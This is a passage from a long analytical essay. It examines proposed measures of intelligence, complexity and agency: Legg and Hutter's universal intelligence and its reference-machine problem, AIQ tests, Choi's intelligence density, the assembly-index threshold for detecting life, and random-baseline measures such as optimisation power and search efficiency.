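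Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then gives 58.

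*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, pointed out that the razor is about choosing between answers, whereas the programs in this formula are more like questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so they should arguably get more weight. But he also noted that if infinitely many environments have a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

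Legg and Hutter argue that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can do only one thing. A basic program that records which actions have led to reward should score higher than either, and programs that remember more or plan further ahead should score higher still. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats the formula's weights as probabilities and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

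### Two environments and two machines

Suppose there are only two environments. The first rewards only pressing the left button and the second only pressing the right button, and each gives a total reward of 1 to an agent that always chooses correctly. On machine A, the shortest programs for them are 2 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On machine B, the lengths are swapped. An agent that tries one button and switches if it gets no reward scores 0.9 in both environments.

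| Agent | Score on machine A | Score on machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| Always right | 0.031 | 0.250 |
| Earns 0.9 in both | 0.253 | 0.253 |

Changing the machine reverses the order of the first two agents, although neither has changed its behaviour. The third agent narrowly leads on both machines. If the second environment's shortest program on machine A were 6 bits long instead of 5, the third agent would score 0.239 and always-left would beat it.

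### Why a constant matters so much

Legg and Hutter knew that agents' relative scores could depend on the reference machine, but they hoped a well-known theorem would limit the problem. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first loads an interpreter, a program that imitates the other machine. So switching machines can lengthen an environment's description by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every environment.

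An extra 100 bits hardly matter to the length of a million-bit description, but they can change its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) explains that the invariance theorem is least helpful for short descriptions, which carry most of the weight. He calls the weighting a "metadefinition" because a suitable reference machine can turn it into virtually any performance measure.

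Hibbard described how to build a reference machine that gives almost all the weight to any one chosen environment. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment, so its weight is 1/2. The programs for all other environments must start with a long row of zeros. With eleven zeros, those environments together weigh less than a thousandth. If the chosen environment is a game of chess against a decent opponent, Deep Blue scores about 0.5 and the basic learning program scores almost nothing.

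*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that even AIXI can do badly. Its main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", and defines an environment that punishes breaking it. As long as the agent obeys the rule, this environment behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all environments. Once the agent disobeys, the environment gives no reward from then on.

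Next, they choose a reference machine that gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and an AIXI built on this machine expects a reward of 0.02 from doing nothing. If it did anything else, it would almost certainly be in the punishing environment, and its expected reward would be at most 0.01/1.01, or slightly under 0.01, so it does nothing. Experience can't correct this behavior, because an agent that obeys the rule sees exactly what it would see in the usual mixture.

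When scored on an ordinary machine, an AIXI of this kind can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. An unmodified AIXI can also score badly if the machine that defines the score is changed. If AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever and any other first action leads to the maximum, AIXI scores almost 0 while agents that start with a different action score almost 1. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Hutter helped invent the measure, and he and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

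These results are consistent with the theorem about interpreters. With ε at 0.01, fewer than ten extra bits are enough to run any ordinary program on the dogmatic machine. Those bits cut the weight of the usual mixture to half a per cent, so the punishing environment outweighs it.

### Natural machines and capable agents

One reply is that these machines are contrived, because nobody would choose a computer on which an elaborate system of punishments has one of the shortest programs. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and expect the ranking of simple agents to be much the same across natural choices of machine.

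A "natural" reference machine is hard to define. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by treating machines as more probable if other machines can imitate them with short interpreters. He looked for a set of probabilities that would stay stable under this rule and found that none exists. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter point out that someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

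A second reply is that the choice of reference machine hardly matters for very capable agents. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if it could practise on sample environments first. This seems right, since practice would show it which environments to expect. More generally, an agent that earns more reward than another in every environment scores higher whatever the weights are, but then nobody needs the weights to tell which is better. The weights matter when each agent does better at some things, as with a person and a chess program, and those are the comparisons people want a single scale for.

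Giving up the preference for simple environments wouldn't help. Hibbard considered a finite collection of environments in which no state occurs twice, and gave equal weight to all those of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, because past events in such a collection give no information about future ones. A useful measure has to give more weight to environments where learning improves performance, and its designer has to choose which environments those are.

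Hibbard would choose weights that reflect the physical world, and Legg and Veness also consider a reference machine with three-dimensional space and simple physics. Such a choice is probably best for anyone who wants to know how useful an agent would be on Earth, but it means giving up the claim to measure intelligence independently of any particular world.

Thomson also had to choose between temperature scales, but his two scales rank bodies in the same order, and a formula converts one into the other. No formula converts an agent's score on one reference machine into its score on another, because the score is a single number that doesn't record which environments the agent did well in. If a free choice can reverse a cross-substrate metric's rankings and no evidence shows which choice is right, that should count heavily against the metric.

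### Algorithmic IQ

Legg and Veness turned the measure into a test they could run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Random sampling produces short programs more often, so a plain average gives them the extra weight the formula requires. They discarded programs that ran for too long. They ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

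They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, one that ignored its observations, three versions of Q-learning (which estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring in each situation), and MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the simpler agents because it learned slowly, so the ranking also depended on trial length.

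Legg and Veness called dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, and swapped the order in which programs output observations and rewards, but the results changed little. They were also somewhat encouraged that the first and only reference machine they tried had worked. This is evidence that the measure can work for simple learning programs, but small changes to one machine don't show what would happen on a very different one. A replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), got similar results for the simpler learning agents but different values for MC-AIXI.

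All of these agents were algorithms of the same general kind, so the test could show that the measure ranks some learning programs sensibly, but not that it can compare a program with an animal or a person.

### Twenty people and a simple algorithm

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the same test to a Q-learning program and to 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers, aged between 20 and 50, from a university department.

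Each person saw between three and nine coloured squares on a screen and could move between some of them. Two other characters, which the researchers called Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern. Good left rewards on the squares it visited and Evil left penalties. Neutral symbols represented the two, so players had to work out which was which. The seven environments lasted from 20 moves in the smallest to 80 in the largest. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random would average 0.

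| | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |

The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). People and the algorithm both did worse on more complex patterns, but the correlation between complexity and performance was weaker for people (−0.26) than for the algorithm (−0.44).

Some features of the experiment favoured the algorithm. The researchers had chosen its settings from 400 combinations by testing them on environments of this kind. They could also reset it between environments, while people carried over whatever they had learned or wrongly assumed. With only 20 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference. But a test of general intelligence should have shown a large difference, because the people could read, plan a holiday and write a Q-learning program, and the algorithm could do none of these.

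Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and that their test scores didn't reflect the real difference between Q-learning and humans. They put most of the blame on the choice of environments. Favouring environments with short descriptions fills a test with very simple patterns and leaves hardly any room for rich interaction. They wanted more weight on environments where an agent has to build on earlier knowledge or interact with other agents. They also warned that a test could be valid for humans and for machines separately and still be useless for placing both on one scale.

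Legg and Hutter started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. People achieve a far wider range of goals than a Q-learning program does, so a test that can't tell them apart isn't measuring intelligence in that sense. A defender of the measure could accept the result, but that would mean departing from this idea of intelligence, even though Legg and Hutter themselves wondered in 2007 whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

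This doesn't refute the original formula. The experiment used a much narrower set of environments, and Legg and Veness said it departed significantly from the measure. They suspected the environments were mostly random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. But nobody can calculate the original formula, so only computable versions can be tested. If a computable version can't distinguish systems that plainly differ, that is a reason to doubt the metric until another version can.

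### Successors and intelligence density

Researchers still use Legg and Hutter's idea, often as a way of thinking rather than a test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it as inspiration for a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence, with no exact threshold. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own difficulty weight. The score is then easy to calculate and the weights are easy to see, but someone still has to choose the tasks and weights. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) uses a language model as the reference machine for a test based on continuing sequences, so the result could depend on which model the testers pick.

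Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, avoids rewards and weighted environments altogether. He defines a system's intelligence density as:

I = log₂ N / C

C is the number of bits needed to describe the system, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help describe the other. The aim is to distinguish a system that has memorised its answers from one that can work them out.

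Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits. The usual method for long multiplication needs that table and about 100 bits of rules, or 800 bits in all, and it works for numbers of any length. By his formula, some simple systems score as follows:

| System | Intelligence density |
|---|---|
| Table of 100 products | 0.01 |
| Table of 10,000 products | 0.0002 |
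| Single logic gate | 0.25 |
| Long multiplication, two-digit numbers | 0.02 |
| Long multiplication, 1,000-digit numbers | 8.3 |

(Choi's paper gives 0.00005 for the larger table, but this seems to be an arithmetical slip.)

A table's density falls as the table gets bigger, because its size grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of answers. The density of long multiplication rises without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit.

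This test largely solves the reference machine problem. Changing the machine changes a description length by at most a constant, and a constant can't stop a quantity from growing without limit. Many other arbitrary choices don't affect the test's result either. Storing a neural network's weights in 32 bits instead of 16 halves its density but doesn't change whether it knows something in Choi's sense.

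However, the test gives only a yes or no. Choi's list of systems that know their subjects includes an addition algorithm, a chess engine, a large language model and the human brain, and the test doesn't rank them. The density does rank systems, but the ranking depends on the user's choices. A logic gate ranks above long multiplication until the numbers reach 31 digits, so the user has to decide how long the numbers should be. The user also has to choose the subject and the level of description. Choi treats a brain described by its synapses and sentences as a different system from the same brain described by its molecules. In practice, someone also has to judge which outputs are independent, and Choi accepts that a poet might count "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" as two outputs where someone else would count one.

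The definition also doesn't require the outputs to be correct or difficult to produce. A program that repeats whatever someone types has a much shorter description than long multiplication and can produce just as many independent outputs, so its density is higher. Choi could answer that repeating and multiplying are different subjects, and that density is always relative to a subject. But then density can't be used to show that a system that multiplies is more intelligent than one that repeats, let alone to compare a brain with a language model.

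Choi's measure describes what a fixed system can already do. He thinks Legg and Hutter's describes the ability to find or adapt a method for each new environment, so he doesn't see his measure as a replacement for theirs. To compare that ability in a person and a machine, someone would still need to decide how much each environment should count.

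## Complexity measures and the assembly index as a test for life

Legg and Hutter's weights depend on description length, one of several quantities that researchers call complexity. Other proposals use complexity as the score itself. PCI measures the complexity of a brain's response to a magnetic pulse, and assembly theory measures the complexity of molecules to tell whether living things made them. If this test worked for any chemistry, space probes could use it to look for life unlike any on Earth.

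But measures of complexity disagree even about strings of digits. Four of the best known are:

- Shannon entropy: in its simplest form, how evenly the different digits occur.
- Kolmogorov complexity: the string's description length, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.
- Logical depth: how long the shortest program that prints the string takes to run.
- Statistical complexity, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989: how much information about earlier digits someone must keep to predict later ones as well as possible.

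The table applies them to four strings, each 2²⁰ (about a million) digits long.

| String | Entropy per digit | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | Low | Low | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1 bit | About a million bits | Low | 0 |
| 010101... | 1 bit | Low | Low | 1 bit |
| Binary digits of pi | 1 bit | Low | Higher | 0, judging by statistics |

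The shortest program for the coin flips is long because it has to contain the whole string, but it finishes quickly because it only has to print it. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* that random objects therefore have little logical depth. A short program can produce the digits of pi, but it has to do a lot of arithmetic. Predicting the alternating string requires remembering one bit, the last digit. Remembering earlier coin flips doesn't help predict the next one, and statistical tests don't distinguish the digits of pi from coin flips.

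So Kolmogorov complexity is highest for the coin flips, logical depth for pi, and statistical complexity for 010101. This simple entropy only separates the zeros from the rest, although entropy measured over longer blocks would also reflect the alternation. None of these results is wrong, because which string is the most complex depends on the measure.

### Counting joins

The chemist Leroy Cronin, the astrobiologist Sara Walker and their colleagues developed assembly theory around another quantity, the assembly index. It is the smallest number of joins needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused without counting its joins again.

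For the word BANANA, the basic parts are the letters B, A and N:

1. N + A = NA
2. NA + NA = NANA
3. B + A = BA
4. BA + NANA = BANANA

No route takes fewer than four joins, so the index is 4. A word with six different letters, such as PLANET, has an index of 5 because it has no repeated part to reuse.

The assembly index depends on the order of the symbols as well as how often they occur. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (Bieniawski, 2026) gives the example of 01010101 and 00011101. Both are half zeros and half ones, so they have the same entropy, but their indices are 3 and 6.

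Of the four long strings, the zeros and the alternating string both have an index of 20, because each join can double the length. The coin flips need tens of thousands of joins, and the digits of pi presumably do too. But pi's digits have low Kolmogorov complexity, like the zeros and the alternating string. Kempes and colleagues argue that the assembly index is the better guide here. Suppose a chemist finds a polymer whose units spell out the first 100 digits of *e*. A short program can calculate those digits, but there were no computers to run it before life existed, so the polymer would have had to form piece by piece like any other.

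A high index alone isn't a sign of life, since a long random polymer has one too. Assembly theory therefore also uses copy number, the number of identical copies of the object. Chance could produce one complicated molecule, but it is very unlikely to produce the same one thousands of times. Kempes and colleagues give a formula that combines the two into a quantity called assembly:

A = Σ e^a × (n − 1) / N

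Here a is the assembly index of each type of object, n is the number of copies of it, and N is the total number of objects. An object with only one copy adds nothing to A. In a sample of 1,000 molecules, 101 copies of a molecule with an index of 10 add about 2,200 to A, while 101 copies of one with an index of 15 add about 327,000. Doubling the number of copies would only about double either figure.

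### From bonds to fragments

For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, excluding those to hydrogen, and each step joins two pieces at a shared atom. The shortest route is hard to find, so researchers have used more than one procedure. The "split-branch" procedure is easier but may miss the shortest route, and it counts the first bond as a step. It gives the amino acid tryptophan an index of 12, while the exact procedure gives 11. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) reports 14.

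Researchers use tandem mass spectrometry to estimate the assembly index of a molecule without knowing its structure. The instrument selects ions of one mass, breaks them up and records the masses of the fragments as peaks. A symmetrical molecule tends to break into identical pieces, so it gives fewer peaks than a molecule with many different parts. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) tested the method on more than 100 molecules of known structure and found a correlation of 0.89 between the index and the number of peaks.

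That is a strong relationship, but the number of peaks is still a proxy, and its error for an unfamiliar molecule has no guaranteed limit. Some complex molecules hardly break at all. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes molecules that give a single peak for this reason. The paper's own machine-learning method estimates the index from simpler spectra. In simulations, its error almost doubled when a model trained on high-energy fragmentation was tested on low-energy fragmentation. The method would therefore need calibration with a space probe's own instrument and settings.

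### The threshold of 15

Marshall and colleagues first used a computer model to estimate how often undirected chemistry would produce a particular molecule. They generated three million branching trees of possible joins, in which some joins were up to 10,000 times as likely as others. Under their assumptions, the chance of forming a given molecule fell to about one in 10²³ at an assembly index between 15 and 20, which would leave too little of the molecule for any instrument to detect.

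They then analysed real samples, fragmenting up to 15 of the most abundant ions in each:

- Living or made by living things: *E. coli*, yeast, seawater, peptides from urine, home-brewed beer, Scotch whisky and the plant compound Taxol.
- Dead: coal, and yeast burned at 200°C and 400°C.
- Made in the laboratory without enzymes: short peptides, the products of sparks in a mixture of gases, and sugar-based reaction mixtures.
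- Inorganic: extracts of quartz, limestone, sandstone and granite.
- Blinded: samples whose origin was unknown during the analysis, including the Murchison meteorite, bay sediment and two biological deposits about 30,000 and 14 million years old.

Only samples that Marshall and colleagues classed as living or biological had an assembly index above about 15. The bay sediment and some of the whisky fell below that threshold. Marshall and colleagues count these as false negatives, which they expected because living things also make many simple molecules. Their claim depends on the fact that no non-living sample scored above the threshold.

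The blinded samples are a strength of the study, but it included few non-living samples of any kind. The researchers also set the threshold using the same results, as with PCI's cut-off. The study named roughly ten types of non-living sample. If ten independent non-living samples all fall below a threshold, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The computer model makes a low rate more plausible, but only if it describes non-living chemistry well.

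Whether many copies of a molecule with a high assembly index are evidence of life is open to doubt, because non-living chemistry isn't random. *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024) argues that natural catalysts could favour a complex molecule enough to cause a false positive. Kempes and colleagues reply that nobody has found a non-living environment that makes objects of arbitrarily high complexity. They also define "selection" broadly enough to include simple differences in reaction rates. On that definition, many copies of a high-index molecule might be good evidence of selection, but showing that life caused the selection would take further evidence.

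Even so, supporters have described the threshold in very general terms. *Measuring Molecular Complexity* (Slocombe and Walker, 2024) presents the theory's conjecture that high-index molecules "will never be found in detectable abundance outside of bioprocesses". *Science Objectives for Flagship-Class Mission Concepts* (2022), a plan to search for life on Saturn's moon Enceladus, calls the index a compelling way to draw a boundary between living and non-living sources.

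### Is it just compression?

Hector Zenil and his colleagues object that the assembly index is an old idea under a new name. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) argue that it belongs to the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods and is equivalent to Shannon entropy. Both approaches find and reuse repeated blocks. Abrahão and colleagues also point out that BANANA, an illustration used by assembly theorists, is a standard example in university courses on compression.

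Kempes and colleagues answer with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters in the same numbers, so they have the same entropy and the same Huffman code, which compresses text using letter frequencies. But their assembly indices are 4 and 5. The index also differs from Lempel–Ziv–Welch (LZW), a common member of the Lempel–Ziv family. Ten joins can build a string of one letter repeated 1,024 times, whereas ten LZW steps cover only 55 letters of it.

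Kempes and colleagues also prove that calculating the assembly index of a string is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. Unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no algorithm that is always fast, such as LZW or Huffman coding, can always give the index.

These arguments show that the index is not the same as entropy, Huffman coding or LZW, but they don't rule out a link to compression. Bieniawski explains that a string's index equals the size of its smallest "straight-line program", a set of rules that rebuilds the string by joining two pieces at a time. Abrahão and colleagues were therefore right that the index measures a kind of compressibility, but it measures the best possible compression of that kind, which ordinary compressors only approach. On 79 binary strings chosen to be hard to build, the eight compressors Bieniawski tested overestimated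 the index by 4% to 20% on average.

How closely two measures agree also depends on the strings being compared. Long strings score higher than short ones on almost any measure, which inflates correlations. Kempes and colleagues removed this effect by rearranging the letters of one 16-letter string, and found a correlation of only 0.25 between the index and LZW. Bieniawski's best compressor is a closer substitute for the index than LZW. Its rank correlation with the index was at least 0.92 among binary strings that were all 30 digits long.

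### Does it do better than simpler measures?

Two quantities can be mathematically different and still sort a set of samples equally well. Height and weight, for example, would each separate adults from toddlers. So the counterexamples don't rebut the other half of the critics' objection, that the index detects life no better than existing measures.

Uthamacumaran and colleagues tested this on data from the 2021 study. For 99 molecules, LZW had a correlation of 0.87 with the assembly index. For the 18 extracts with available spectra, run-length encoding, which replaces a row of identical symbols with a count, had a correlation of 0.90. They concluded that the simpler measures separated living from non-living samples at least as well as the index did.

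The evidence for "better" is weak because 18 extracts are too few to rank several good classifiers. Their comparison of the 99 molecules also tested whether molecules were organic, not whether life made them, and the Murchison meteorite contains organic molecules that no living thing made. Still, it was up to the supporters of a new measure to compare it with others, and the 2021 paper had not reported such a comparison.

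Kempes and colleagues reply that the correlations mostly reflect molecular size. They add that only the assembly index has been shown to be recoverable from physical measurements, since mass spectrometry, infrared spectroscopy and nuclear magnetic resonance give consistent values. This agreement is good evidence that the index is a real property of molecules, as agreement between thermometers was for temperature. But molecular weight is also a real, measurable property, and weight alone doesn't show whether something was alive. Kempes and colleagues expect the index to make fewer errors than purely algorithmic measures, but they don't report a comparison of error rates.

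In the 2021 study, Marshall and colleagues used a straight-line formula to estimate the assembly index of each unknown ion from its number of peaks. An even simpler test, a threshold on the number of peaks, would therefore have sorted the samples in exactly the same way. Assembly theory offers a reason why many peaks might indicate life, but it did not improve the sorting in that experiment.

Rutter and colleagues, who include Cronin, compared the index with two older measures of molecular complexity, the Bertz and Böttcher scores. They divided a database of natural products into molecules above and below an assembly index of between 15 and 20, then checked how well the older scores reproduced the division. The older scores had false-positive rates of 17% to 32%. But the index had defined the two groups, so its own error rate was necessarily zero. The result shows that the measures disagree,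 but not which one is better at detecting life.

The result for benzo(j)fluoranthene, a molecule found in meteorites, is more useful. Its Bertz score is about 1,000, which is typical of molecules with an assembly index of 15, but its structure is so repetitive that its actual index is 6. Someone relying on the Bertz score might therefore mistake the molecule for a sign of life, and using the assembly index would prevent that.

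Rutter and colleagues also compared natural products with PubChem, a general database of about 100 million molecules that includes many synthetic drugs. Among molecules with the same number of bonds, those in PubChem had the higher average index. So for a given size, a higher index did not mean a molecule was more likely to come from a living thing. The researchers suggest that some of PubChem's most complex molecules could serve as signs of technology. To use the index on a space probe, scientists would need a comparison with the chemistry of a lifeless planet, which neither database represents.

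A fair test would use new samples from living and nonliving sources, with molecules of similar size in both groups. Researchers would fix a threshold for each measure in advance and compare error rates on the same samples. They should also check whether adding the index to the simpler measures improves accuracy. Suppose the peak count sorts 90 of 100 samples correctly and the index sorts 91. If the peak count also missorts every sample that the index missorts, combining them gains almost nothing over the index alone. If they fail on different samples, using both could help a lot.

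If a new measure's supporters haven't tested it against simpler ones on the same data, that is a warning sign, because its success may be due to something as ordinary as size. A measure that passes such a test could still be wrong outside the samples used.

### Minerals above the threshold

In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) looked for non-living objects with a high assembly index. They calculated the index for strongly bonded clusters of atoms that are thought to form in solution or in melts before becoming part of a mineral crystal.

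| Mineral containing the cluster | Split-branch index | Exact index |
|---|---|---|
| Fluor-uvite (a tourmaline) | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

Marshall and colleagues set their threshold using the split-branch procedure, and four of these clusters score above 15 by that procedure. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the equivalent threshold for exact values would be 13 or 14. Ewingite and ilmajokite are well above that too.

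Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) reply in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* that these values were calculated, whereas the threshold came from measurements. They say the clusters form so many different combinations with other ions in solution that nobody could count identical copies. They also say the threshold of 15 applies only to organic molecules held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Minerals have different building blocks, so they would need their own threshold.

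Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’*, answer that the bonds in their clusters are largely covalent, and that chemists have studied similar clusters in solution. Some of these minerals form crystals up to a millimetre across, which suggests at least a billion copies of the cluster. The team had also used the assembly theorists' calculator, with advice from two of their critics.

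Researchers also dispute whether life helped make these minerals. Ewingite and paddlewheelite need an oxygen-rich environment, which Earth has because of photosynthesis. Hazen and colleagues first wrote that ilmajokite forms with no biological influence, but they accept in their reply that their earlier work had described it as "biologically mediated" too. They maintain that microbes did not help the crystals grow, and that a lifeless planet with similar chemistry could produce them.

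Walker and colleagues are right that nobody has measured the index of these clusters, and that a threshold for organic molecules need not hold for minerals. But accepting this defence means giving up much of the original claim. The 2021 paper said that the index could detect any molecule-based life, whatever elements it was made of. If each class of object needs its own threshold, researchers need living and non-living examples of that class to set it. They would have no such examples for an unfamiliar form of life, and the index was supposed to make them unnecessary. As Hazen and colleagues put it, a theory that covers only organic molecules can't be the sole basis for a test that assumes nothing about life's chemistry.

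Counting joins gives an assembly index in any setting where someone has chosen the building blocks, but Walker and colleagues say that an index of 18 in an organic liquid can't be compared with an index of 18 in a mineral. If so, the index differs from temperature, since 50°C has the same physical meaning in both materials. Kempes and colleagues liken the index to temperature because both use the same scale everywhere.

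Another warning sign is treating a threshold drawn from a limited set of samples as a universal boundary. The samples in the 2021 study could support a provisional threshold for organic molecules in a certain mass range, measured in a certain way, but they could not show whether that threshold holds for mineral clusters or for the organic chemistry of a cold moon such as Titan.

The general idea behind the threshold may still be right. Hazen and colleagues think the assembly index of clusters in minerals stays below 25, while some biological molecules go above 30, so a higher threshold might work for both. For organic molecules, *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* proposes a direct test, in which chemists would try to make detectable amounts of high-index molecules in a single vessel, starting from compounds with one carbon atom and using nothing from living things. The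 conditions should also produce other complex molecules, so that the chemists couldn't just tune them to make one compound. If they made a molecule with an index of 20 this way, the threshold of 15 would be wrong even for organic chemistry. If many varied attempts stayed below 15, the threshold would be much better supported.

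## Measures of agency and optimisation against a random baseline

The assembly index threshold of 15 depends partly on a model of what undirected chemistry could make by chance. Several proposed measures of agency, a system's capacity to steer events towards a goal, similarly compare what the system does with what a random process, the baseline, would have done in its place.

### Optimisation power

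The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a simple version. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

If a system achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes, the share of outcomes at least as good is 1/1,024 and its optimisation power is 10 bits. The 2023 review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes, where the share is 2/8 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the measure replaces the share with the probability of doing at least this well by default.

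The formula doesn't include how the system reached the outcome. Suppose a lock has 1,024 possible codes. Opening it counts as 10 bits both for someone who knew the code and for someone who found it by trying codes all afternoon. An early reader of Yudkowsky's post complained about this and thought the measure mostly reflected the size of the problem. Yudkowsky did not equate these bits with intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

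An observer also has to know what the system prefers. If someone tosses a coin 30 times, any resulting sequence would count as a 30-bit success for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore calls something an optimiser only if stating its goal and its power shortens the description of what happens. Stating a random-looking sequence as the goal takes about 30 bits, so it doesn't make the description any shorter.

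### The amoeba and the flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency does take effort into account:

K = log₁₀ (cost of random search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

For the lock, someone who guesses at random and forgets past guesses needs 1,024 tries on average. Someone who works through the codes in order needs about 512, which gives a K of 0.3. Someone who knows the code needs one try, which gives a K of 3.

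Chis-Ciure and Levin's amoeba takes about 100 seconds to crawl 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, up a chemical gradient towards food. To estimate how long it would take without the gradient, they divide the square of the distance by the rate at which such cells wander at random, 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. This gives about 17,500 seconds, so K is about 2.2. Another common version of the formula halves the random time, which lowers K by 0.3.

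Barium chloride destroys the heads of most flatworms within three days, but by day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts in these heads are either more or less active than usual. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing a particular ten of them, and there are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. They imagine 100,000 stem cells each trying one combination every 30 hours. At that rate, trying every combination would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

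One baseline is a cell wandering through space at a speed biologists have measured, while the other is a list of gene combinations whose length depends on a guess about how many genes matter.

### Changing the assumptions

The figures in the third row below are Chis-Ciure and Levin's. The others come from changing one assumption in the flatworm calculation and keeping the rest.

| Genes the worm has to change | K |
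|---|---|
| 2 of 2,700 | 0.1 |
| 5 of 2,700 | 9 |
| 10 of 2,700 | 21 |
| 20 of 2,700 | 44 |
| 10 of all 138,026 | 38 |

The worm does the same thing in every row. If two genes were enough, a random search would take about 46 days, and the worm would hardly beat chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe 21 as a minimum, but that holds only if tolerance needs at least ten particular genes.

The amoeba's score also depends on the length of its journey. Over ten times the distance, random wandering takes a hundred times as long, while crawling straight there takes only ten times as long. So the same amoeba would have a K of 3.2 if it followed a gradient for a millimetre at the same speed. The longer journey raises the score although the amoeba is no cleverer, so in this case K doesn't automatically adjust for the difficulty of the task, contrary to what Chis-Ciure and Levin say.

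The flatworm calculation also assumes that nine correct genes are no better than none. If each correct gene helped a little, stem cells could change one gene at a time and keep whatever helped. With 100,000 cells, they could try every gene in each round. If the helpful change then spread to all the cells, they would have all ten correct genes in ten rounds, or under two weeks. Measured against the same baseline, this crude trial and error would have a K of almost 22, slightly higher than the worm's.

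Another reader found a similar problem with optimisation power. Climbing the only hill in a landscape seems to take less ability than finding the highest of many hills, but both get the same score if the summit takes up the same fraction of each landscape. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring only the size of the target, and that how hard a problem is depends on who is searching.

### A protein that outscores the flatworm

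A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, often within a second. Suppose a chain has 100 links and each link can take three positions, which gives about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying them all at a trillion shapes a second would take about 5 × 10³⁵ seconds. If the protein folds in one second, its K is about 36, far above the flatworm's 21.

The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal used this type of calculation in the 1960s to show that proteins can't fold by random search. Forces between the links of the protein chain make some partly folded shapes more stable than others, and this guides the chain towards its final shape, roughly as a valley guides a stream. These forces explain the folding without any need to say that the protein is looking for something.

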